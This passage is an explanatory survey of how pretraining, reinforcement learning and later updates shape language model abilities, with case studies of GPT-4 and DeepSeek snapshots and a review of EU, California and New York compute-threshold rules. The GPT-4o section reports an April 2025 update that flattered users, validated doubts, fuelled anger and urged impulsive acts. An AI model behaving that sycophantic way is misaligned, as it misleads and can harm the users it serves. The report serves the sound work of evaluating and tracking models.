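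where u, v and w are fitted constants. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, depending on which model sizes the researchers included in the fit. Ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. A base with more pretraining therefore starts higher and also gains faster.

Models with lower pretraining loss generally scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the two rankings almost matched. The rank correlation was −0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10^20, where −1 would be a perfect match. A curve fitted to pretraining loss explained 70% of the variation in scores before reinforcement learning and 98% at 10^20 FLOP. The extra training brought scores closer to what the bases would predict, which fits the view that the base largely determines what models built on it can become.

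The law also predicted results for runs that weren't used to fit it. When the researchers left out one run at a time, the typical error was 1.9 points with a loss estimated from N and T, and 1.0 with the measured loss. For extra runs with 32 million and 410 million parameters, the errors were 2.3 and 1.7 points. Leaving out all the models with 680 million parameters raised the error for those models to 4.8 points, so extrapolating to larger models is riskier.

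### How to divide the compute

With a small total budget, most of the compute should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little on a weak base. As the budget grows, extra pretraining adds less and the best share for reinforcement learning rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. When Shen and colleagues also used the law to choose the best model size, the share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Many other splits do nearly as well, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

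The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on the number of attempts. For all but the smallest model, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Someone who can check many attempts should therefore put more compute into pretraining than someone who needs the first answer to be right.

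The joint law treats reinforcement-learning compute as one number, which hides how that compute is divided. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held the total roughly fixed and varied how much went to generating attempts, updating the model and grading. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training reward was highest when about 72% of compute went to updates if simple rules graded the answers, but about 44% if a second model did. The best runs scored 70% to 71% on standard mathematics tests, so the split matters more for efficiency than for explaining large gaps in ability.

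### Easy and hard chess puzzles

In chess, researchers can also measure which moves training favours. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning in a model with 50 million parameters. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also raised the probability of wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 barely changed.

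On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. Supervised tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the right move the most likely, though a different wrong move still had a substantial share.

The researchers also tested whether training had only sharpened the earlier model. If it had, raising all the move probabilities to one fixed power would reproduce the change. The best such power accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models across all positions. This is good evidence against uniform sharpening, although the test covers single moves, while Karan and Du's method sharpens whole solutions.

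This result is weaker evidence that the correct moves were new. A move with a 4% probability turns up at least once in 100 attempts 98% of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' standard, the earlier model could already find it. The study also compares the final model with the supervised-tuned model, not the pretrained base. The models improved mostly by considering more and better alternatives, and they still struggled to find lines of more than five moves.

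### The mathematics check and its limits

To see whether the law holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 versions saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same supervised tuning on worked solutions and the same kind of reinforcement learning. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher afterwards, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The relationship between loss and score also became tighter as reinforcement learning continued. But all 14 versions were the same size and came from one run, so they can't be used to test the effect of model size or different data.

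Chess is much simpler than language. The models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle had one accepted solution, and the task required no knowledge of the world. The largest model trained with reinforcement learning was tiny by current standards. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers, which come from a controlled setting, as predictions for language models.

The straight-line term is also only a local approximation, since scores must eventually level off. Only the smallest models were trained long enough to estimate that ceiling. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for bases with lower loss. This is the most direct evidence in the study that pretraining limits the scores reinforcement learning can reach, but it comes from ten runs at one model size.

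### Data and the response to training

The chess models all learned from the same kind of data, so a lower loss always meant a better base for the task. Bases trained on different data can respond very differently to the same post-training, even when they were trained with the same amount of compute.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by changing a tiny part of the pretraining data. Their word problems shared the same logic but had different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained bases on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting and added a few problems with only 2 operations in another. Every base was the same size and trained on the same number of tokens, so each used the same compute, about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to every base, using a mixture of the two settings.

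When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, with the same compute, the trained model could solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60%.

Mid-training can supply abilities the base lacks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Putting 80% of the budget into mid-training gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that difficulty. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, putting 80% into reinforcement learning worked better, but a combination of the two still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

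Similar differences appear in full-size models. Qwen bases usually gain more from reinforcement learning than Llama bases do. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues in which Llama models caught up with stronger Qwen bases after mid-training on structured reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe related work that traces the difference to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the answer. Reinforcement learning improved bases that already showed these habits but did little for those that didn't.

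A base's score before post-training may not reveal the difference, as with the two OLMo 2 versions that had equal starting scores in arithmetic. Pretraining compute is therefore a reasonable guide to a base's potential within a family that shares data and methods, but a much poorer guide across families. Even within a family, mid-training that adds only a few percent to the compute could greatly change how much the base gains from reinforcement learning.

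## Following one base through successive updates

A developer also creates a new sibling when it updates a model without changing its name. In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it, each with new post-training. A score measured on one of these versions, or snapshots, may not hold for the next. Testers comparing two snapshots often don't know what changed, or even that anything did.

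### How to track a model that keeps its name

An undated model name can point to different weights from one month to the next, so a tester should use a dated snapshot wherever the developer offers one. When DeepSeek released V3.1, it pointed two existing names in its API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) at the new model's two modes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed over two months.

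Developers also retire old snapshots, so the tester should save every full response as well as the scores. If a grader later turns out to be faulty, the tester can regrade the saved responses.

The questions should stay the same and unpublished, so that neither different questions nor contamination can explain a change in scores. The temperature, output limit, tools and grader should also stay the same, but each model should use its own chat template. DeepSeek-V3.1's template differs from V3's, and giving both models V3's would handicap V3.1.

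Even an unchanged model gives different answers on different days. Kaplan measures this variation with a null test, which compares two runs of the same model and should find no difference beyond noise. A difference between snapshots has to exceed that noise to count as a change. If no change is found, the report should give the largest change that the test could have missed. Suppose a new snapshot is tested on 400 questions and correctly answers 20 that the old one got wrong, but gets 20 others wrong that the old one got right. The average score is the same, but the standard error of the difference is √40/400, or 1.6 points, so a real change of about 3 points in either direction is still possible.

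Kaplan also recommends testing with reasoning switched on and off. In one experiment, he fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behavior as the share grew. Kaplan induced this change deliberately in a small model, so it isn't clear how often ordinary updates have hidden effects like this.

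A change in the answers doesn't have to come from training. The company may have edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), begun routing some requests to another model, or introduced a fault in the software that runs the model. There are ways to tell these apart:

- **System prompt:** Send the questions through the API with a fixed system prompt, and compare the results with those from the chat app.
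- **Routing:** Ask one question many times. If the answers fall into two distinct groups, such as short, fast ones and long, slow ones, more than one model may be answering.
- **Serving faults:** Repeat the test some days later, or run an open model's weights on other hardware. A fault should disappear, while a change in the weights should remain.

Reproducible software makes the last check much easier. *DeepSeek-V4* describes low-level code designed to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use, regardless of which other requests the chips are processing. If a service runs on such code and the input and sampling are fixed, a different answer means the weights or the software has changed.

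### The March and June versions of GPT-4

The first well-known dispute over a model's updates began in July 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When the models were asked to reason step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply between March and June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

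Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study had found changes in behaviour, not a loss of capability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic. They tried 500 composite numbers, and the March version nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The models often listed the possible divisors without checking them. The June version's programs could not run directly because it had added formatting marks around the code.

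Chen and colleagues later revised the study. They added 500 composite numbers, ran the programs again without the extra text, and included a new task of counting "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The table gives GPT-4's percentage scores in the revised version.

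| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, with a request to reason | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Prime or composite, answer only | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Happy numbers, with a request to reason | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Code, as written | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Code, without the extra text | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Questions that need several searches | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 | 82.4 |

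The code results support Narayanan and Kapoor. Without the formatting marks, the June version beat the March one by 18 points, although that is only nine problems on a 50-problem test. In the search test, the same flaw penalized the March version instead. It could find the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

The results on primes are less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced test. But the March version scored 84%, which it couldn't have done by always guessing "prime". The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than half are even and about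 95% have a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise composites with small factors and guessed on the rest.

Guessing explains the happy-number results even less well. The March version's score rose from 27% to 84% when it wrote out its working, so the working must have helped.

The June version no longer reasoned when asked to, and this finding survives the reply. Its average response to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the two versions were much closer in accuracy. This doesn't prove that the June version had lost the ability to reason, since another prompt might have brought the reasoning back. But anyone whose software relied on the old prompt would have seen a large drop in accuracy either way. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about products built on the API.

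Small changes in format can matter just as much. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer "[yes]" or "[no]", with the brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time, but the June version complied only 0.5% of the time because it capitalized the first letter.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that fine-tuning mainly brings out or suppresses what a model acquired in pretraining. This was a reasonable view in 2023, but reasoning training has since made it a less reliable rule.

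The study doesn't show whether GPT-4 got better or worse overall. James Zou, one of its three authors, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Willison (2023) was sceptical of the decline and suggested that the lack of release notes might be the bigger story. Such notes would have left outsiders with much less guesswork about what OpenAI had changed.

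### From DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2

The DeepSeek-V3 line is easier to follow because the weights are public and DeepSeek-AI has described some of the training. The company updated V3 in March 2025 (V3-0324) and R1 in May (R1-0528), then replaced both with V3.1, which can answer directly or reason first. V3.2 followed in December. The table gives percentage scores, nearly all from the company's own tests.

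| Test | V3 | V3-0324 | V3.1 direct | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 reasoning | V3.2 reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 59.4 | 66.3 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 93.1 | – |
| AIME 2025 | – | 51.3 | 49.8 | – | 87.5 | 88.4 | 93.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 55.1 | 68.4 | 53.3 | 71.6 | 76.3 | – |
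| Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | – | 8.5 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 25.1 |

The updates to V3 and R1 are the cleanest comparisons because the base apparently stayed the same. V3-0324 scored 20 points higher than V3 on AIME 2024, which is half the original gap between V3 and R1. R1-0528 scored 18 points higher than R1 on Aider-Polyglot and doubled its score on Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, R1-0528 was still a fine-tuned version of the late-2024 V3, but it used nearly twice as many tokens as R1 on AIME 2025. Some of its gain therefore comes from more inference compute.

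The table omits LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified because their test conditions changed. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* lists that model at 49.2% on LiveCodeBench, while DeepSeek's model card for V3.1 lists it at 43.0%. The weights are the same, so the difference probably comes from the questions, which LiveCodeBench adds to over time. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and R1-0528 scored 44.6%, but DeepSeek-AI tested R1 with the fixed Agentless procedure and R1-0528 as an agent, so the lower score isn't evidence that the update made R1 worse at repairing software.

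V3.1 breaks the comparison because DeepSeek-AI trained the base further. It extended the V3 base with 630 billion tokens at a text length of 32,000 tokens and 209 billion at 128,000. By the 6ND rule, that is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (8.39 × 10^11) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP,

or nearly 6% of V3's pretraining compute. It is almost certainly more than all of R1's post-training took. The 13-point gain on Aider-Polyglot from V3-0324 to V3.1's direct mode could therefore come from the extra pretraining, the new post-training or both.

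V3.1's scores also fell slightly on a few tests. The 1.5-point drop on AIME 2025 amounts to less than half a question, which is too small to be meaningful. The 1.8-point drop on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to dismiss because that test has over 2,000 questions.

NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus Overview* describes the next snapshot as fixing mixed languages and stray characters and performing better as an agent. DeepSeek-AI then trained the Terminus base on another 946 billion tokens to make V3.2. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the purpose was to introduce sparse attention, in which each token draws on 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. By this point, the base had been trained on about 12% more tokens than the 14.8 trillion in V3's original pretraining.

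DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of this change by giving an experimental version, V3.2-Exp, the same post-training strategy as Terminus. The two models did about equally well on standard benchmarks and had closely matched ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. This is a good way to compare models when extra pretraining has changed the base. If the new base gives similar results under the old post-training, later gains probably come from better post-training.

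The bases' own scores also suggest that the extra pretraining changed little on short tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval scores for V3.2's base that are all within 2.5 points of those for V3's base. But bases with equal scores can respond very differently to reinforcement learning, as the two OLMo 2 versions did, so the check with identical post-training is stronger evidence.

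*DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the final model's gains to more reinforcement learning and reports that post-training used over 10% as much compute as pretraining. If the comparison is with V3's original pretraining, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice R1's total.

The released V3.2 didn't show everything its base could support. DeepSeek-AI trained it to keep its reasoning short, but also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, on only reasoning data and with a weaker length penalty. Speciale scored 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with about 35,000 tokens per answer, while V3.2 scored 25.1% with about 21,000. An update that tightened the length penalty could therefore look like a loss of ability.

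The V3 line ends there. DeepSeek-V4 has new bases pretrained from scratch, so comparing it with V3.2 no longer isolates the effects of changes made after pretraining. Tracking has to start again with V4's dated snapshots, such as the one in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can make a model worse even when its test scores look good. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

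OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. It also believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed.

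The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because its other results were good.

Tracking only ability would probably have missed the change too. A fixed test set should therefore include questions about behaviour, such as how the model responds to a user who is plainly wrong or about to do something rash, with a separate score for each kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's tests, the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted. Fixed questions can't cover every problem, so someone should also read a sample of ordinary conversations from each snapshot.

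The withdrawal also shows why the system prompt needs a separate check. OpenAI edited the prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday, Monday morning and Wednesday could have seen three different behaviours under the same name. The first change would have come from the prompt alone and the second from the weights.

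### Abilities lost in post-training

A steady average can also hide lost abilities. On the medical exam in the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was between right and wrong, 8.2% of the answers became wrong in the June version and 4.0% became right.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted such losses question by question. They compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Forgetting is the share of questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, so the researchers subtract an estimate of the losses due to chance:

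F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

where a_before and a_after are the accuracies and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses, since a model that guesses among k options is wrong k − 1 times for each time it is right.

Suppose a model's accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70% because its answers change from right to wrong on 15% of the questions and from wrong to right on 5%. Chance is expected to account for 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2% of the questions lost, so the adjusted forgetting is 13%. Average accuracy alone would show a loss of 10 percentage points.

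Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than earlier research had suggested. One study they cite found that repeated fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by about 10%, and another found a loss of about 2% from supervised tuning followed by preference tuning. In the widely used models that they tested, the damage depended on the stage:

- **Further pretraining on code or mathematics** caused low to moderate forgetting across most subjects, with little gain elsewhere. Larger models forgot less.
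- **Instruction tuning** also caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved.
- **Reasoning training from a base** caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning but larger gains in mathematics and logic.
- **Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model** changed little when the dataset was small. With large datasets the results were mixed, and models trained narrowly on code forgot the most.

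Some of this forgetting is only a change in answer format, since the coding models sometimes put their answers inside Python code or gave a number when the question required a letter. The evidence on culture is also limited because that category has only two question sets, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The correction accounts for guessing but not for ordinary variation between runs, which a null test would measure.

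Merging the old and new weights didn't reliably restore what a model had lost. Averaging Qwen2.5-Coder with its base made it worse, even when the base made up only a small share of the average. Each merge combined only two versions, while earlier work often merged eight or more.

In several controlled experiments, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that, across tasks and models, supervised tuning caused a larger average drop in performance on tasks outside the training. *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same even when both methods performed equally well on the new task. These results fit the experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which supervised tuning lowered scores outside mathematics far more often than reinforcement learning did.

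*RL's Razor* also offers a way to predict forgetting without testing the old tasks. It measures how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × log(p₀(y)/p(y)),

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. Suppose the original model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, and the paper's rule predicts much more forgetting. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a small divergence.

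This probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that the divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised tuning learned a scientific question-answering task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the model's existing internal circuits.

Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting from the two methods and grouped them together. Their survey compared models from different developers that differed in data as well as method, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments about the methods themselves, but better evidence about released models, where the choice of data may matter more.

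*FOREVER* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a series of tasks and measured forgetting by its loss on the earlier ones. The loss rose about seven times as fast early in training as it did later. If larger models behave the same way, a short update can cause much of the forgetting that a long one would, so a developer's description of an update as minor doesn't justify skipping the full set of tests.

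## What the differences mean for rules based on training compute

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP puts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on the same side of the line, although R1 solved twice as many AIME 2024 problems. Gaps like this are the basis of an argument against using training compute in law:

1. These rules sort models by training compute.
2. Most training compute goes into pretraining.
3. Models built on the same base have nearly equal totals but can differ widely in capability.
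4. Training compute therefore can't rank models by capability.

The conclusion is sound, at least for models that share a base. It weakens the case for the rules less than it seems to, because a compute threshold can be useful even if it doesn't rank models by capability.

### Thresholds as a first filter

People who defend thresholds reply that compute only selects the models that deserve a closer look. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The developer can contest this with evidence such as benchmark results. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

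Compute also has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it in advance, before there is a model to test for capabilities. The Commission expects them to make this estimate before pretraining starts, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold.

If the threshold is only a filter, a capability gap between siblings does little harm when both models are above it, because both get an evaluation, which can reveal the gap. The harm comes below the threshold, where the stronger sibling may escape attention. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, and R1's post-training added at most about 5%. The presumption therefore doesn't apply to R1, although R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics when it appeared in January 2025. A regulator would have had to notice R1 and designate it.

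Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The EU's AI Office has limited resources, and the figure gives it a clear cutoff. This seems likely, and it makes the cutoff's failure to catch models like R1 more serious.

### Whether later training changes the total

The claim that most compute goes into pretraining fits V3 and R1 but is weaker for the models of late 2026, whose developers use far more compute for post-training. Post-training compute counts toward the legal total, so it can take a model over a threshold. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and another 3% would bring the total to 10^25. V3.2's post-training had already taken over 10% as much compute as its pretraining.

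But the compute count is too imprecise to reflect a small but effective addition. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. The 5% added for R1 is well inside that margin, even though it produced most of a 41-point gap on AIME.

Even if post-training used more compute, rules based on compute would still have this problem, because the same amount can have very different effects. When Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 95 sources of tasks with the same settings, the resulting models scored between 0% and 32.3% on a set of software repair tasks and could not have been ranked by their training compute.

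### What a base's total says about its descendants

A defender of rules based on training compute can accept that models built on the same base differ and still argue that the base's total training compute indicates the best they can reach. The chess study by Shen and colleagues supports this, since bases with lower pretraining loss nearly always scored higher after reinforcement learning. On this view, it is reasonable to treat V3 and R1 alike, because anyone who had V3's base needed only about 5% more GPU time to make a model like R1.

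That is a good reason to regulate bases, but compute is a less reliable guide than loss. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, bases trained with equal compute responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning because of a difference in 1% of their pretraining data. Better methods also raise the best result anyone can get from a base, as GPT-2's late gains in school arithmetic showed. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets through more capable models over time.

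The Commission can change the threshold to keep up with the technology, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed it at 10^25 FLOP in September 2026.

Caputo argues more broadly that rules tied to pretraining will become less suitable because developers are running out of good training text and turning to other methods. Many people held this view in early 2025. Developers have since adopted those methods without giving up on pretraining, as the larger bases of DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi K3 show. Pretraining compute is still an informative guide to capability, though a less complete one than before.

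### How the European Union counts later training

Developers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's general rule is that all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts toward the threshold. That covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

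The guidelines exclude evaluations, failed experiments whose only use was to inform the researchers, and the training of reward models from the compute total. They also exclude the training of "parent" models used in distillation, which matters for models that share a base. DeepSeek-AI trained more than ten teachers for V4 and distilled them into one student. It could apparently omit the teachers' training from the student's total, whereas the same reinforcement learning applied directly to the student would count. For a model as close to the threshold as V4 Pro, the choice of method could decide whether the presumption applies.

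The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main pretraining run and including all later training by the same developer. A draft of the guidelines would have allowed a model modified by its own developer to count as a new model, but the final version dropped this, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By the Commission's definition, V3 and R1 are one model at different stages.

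The advantages of this approach are that a developer can't avoid its duties by renaming an update and must assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle of any model above the threshold. If the Commission has accepted that such a model isn't among the most advanced, the developer must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. Reasoning training that greatly raised the model's scores would presumably count as such a change. But developers have no equivalent duty for models below the threshold, so they can release a much stronger model built on the same base without triggering a systemic-risk assessment.

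The lifecycle rule may also affect deadlines. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines extend this transition to a model's whole lifecycle. DeepSeek-V3.2 may therefore have the later deadline, even though it came out in December 2025, because it descends from V3's pretraining run. The deadline for a closed model could likewise depend on whether it shares a base with an earlier model, which outsiders can rarely confirm.

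Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

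### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review.

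SB 53 deals with updates more directly than the EU's threshold does. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so two models built on the same base can require separate reports. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A weakness of the rule is that each large developer sets its own criteria for a substantial modification in the framework it publishes.

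New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed the cost test and the distillation rule, which made the definition almost identical to California's. The bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also has the same reporting duty as California's law for substantially modified versions.

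The change matters because distillation adds little to the student's own training compute. The old rule would have covered a small student of a frontier model, but it would also have covered weak students with no dangerous abilities. A regulator would also have needed to establish where a model's training data came from, which is often hard.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
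| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Developer's own later training | Counts towards the same model | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total |
| Updates | Continuous risk assessment above the threshold | New report after substantial modification | New report after substantial modification |
| Revenue condition for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
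| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with fines possible | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The two state laws are less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. Their definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training run, so the modified model seems to qualify. But they define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a company that added only a little fine-tuning would seem to fall outside that definition.

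Both states have ways to revise their rules. California's Department of Technology is to advise legislators on the law's scope as technology changes, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a summary of the bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists some of the factors involved, including how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can easily tell whether they meet a training compute threshold, but this is hard for outsiders to verify because the leading American companies don't publish their totals.

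Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. Starting in 2028, an office within the department must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the law. Federal legislation could supersede both laws, though. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's separate standard conflicts with the Trump administration's push for comprehensive federal legislation.

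### The EU's one-third test

The Commission treats later training differently when another company does it. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The word "indicative" allows for exceptions, although the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as if it were the whole test.

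R1's training would fall far short of the one-third threshold. V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, a third of which is about 929,000. R1 took 147,000, including R1-Zero, so a company that repeated all of that training on V3's base would need more than six times as many GPU-hours to reach the threshold. In FLOP, the unit the Commission uses, R1's share is probably even smaller.

Heavy mid-training is more likely to meet the criterion. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's 2 trillion, and the 7-billion-parameter Llemma started from Code Llama and added about 200 billion more. If one outside company had done all the extra training, it would have used about 35% of the original compute, just over a third. Meeting the criterion therefore depends on how much text a company adds, even though reasoning training can greatly improve a model's mathematics and programming with far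 less compute.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, since training on the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model. It also wanted to spare the many companies that make minor adaptations. The guidelines also justify the criterion on the grounds that the Commission expects training on this scale to change a model significantly, but R1 shows that a model can change significantly with much less compute.

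A fallback applies when the modifying company can't learn or estimate the original model's compute. The line is then a third of the relevant legal threshold:

model with systemic risk: 10^25/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

other general-purpose model: 10^23/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

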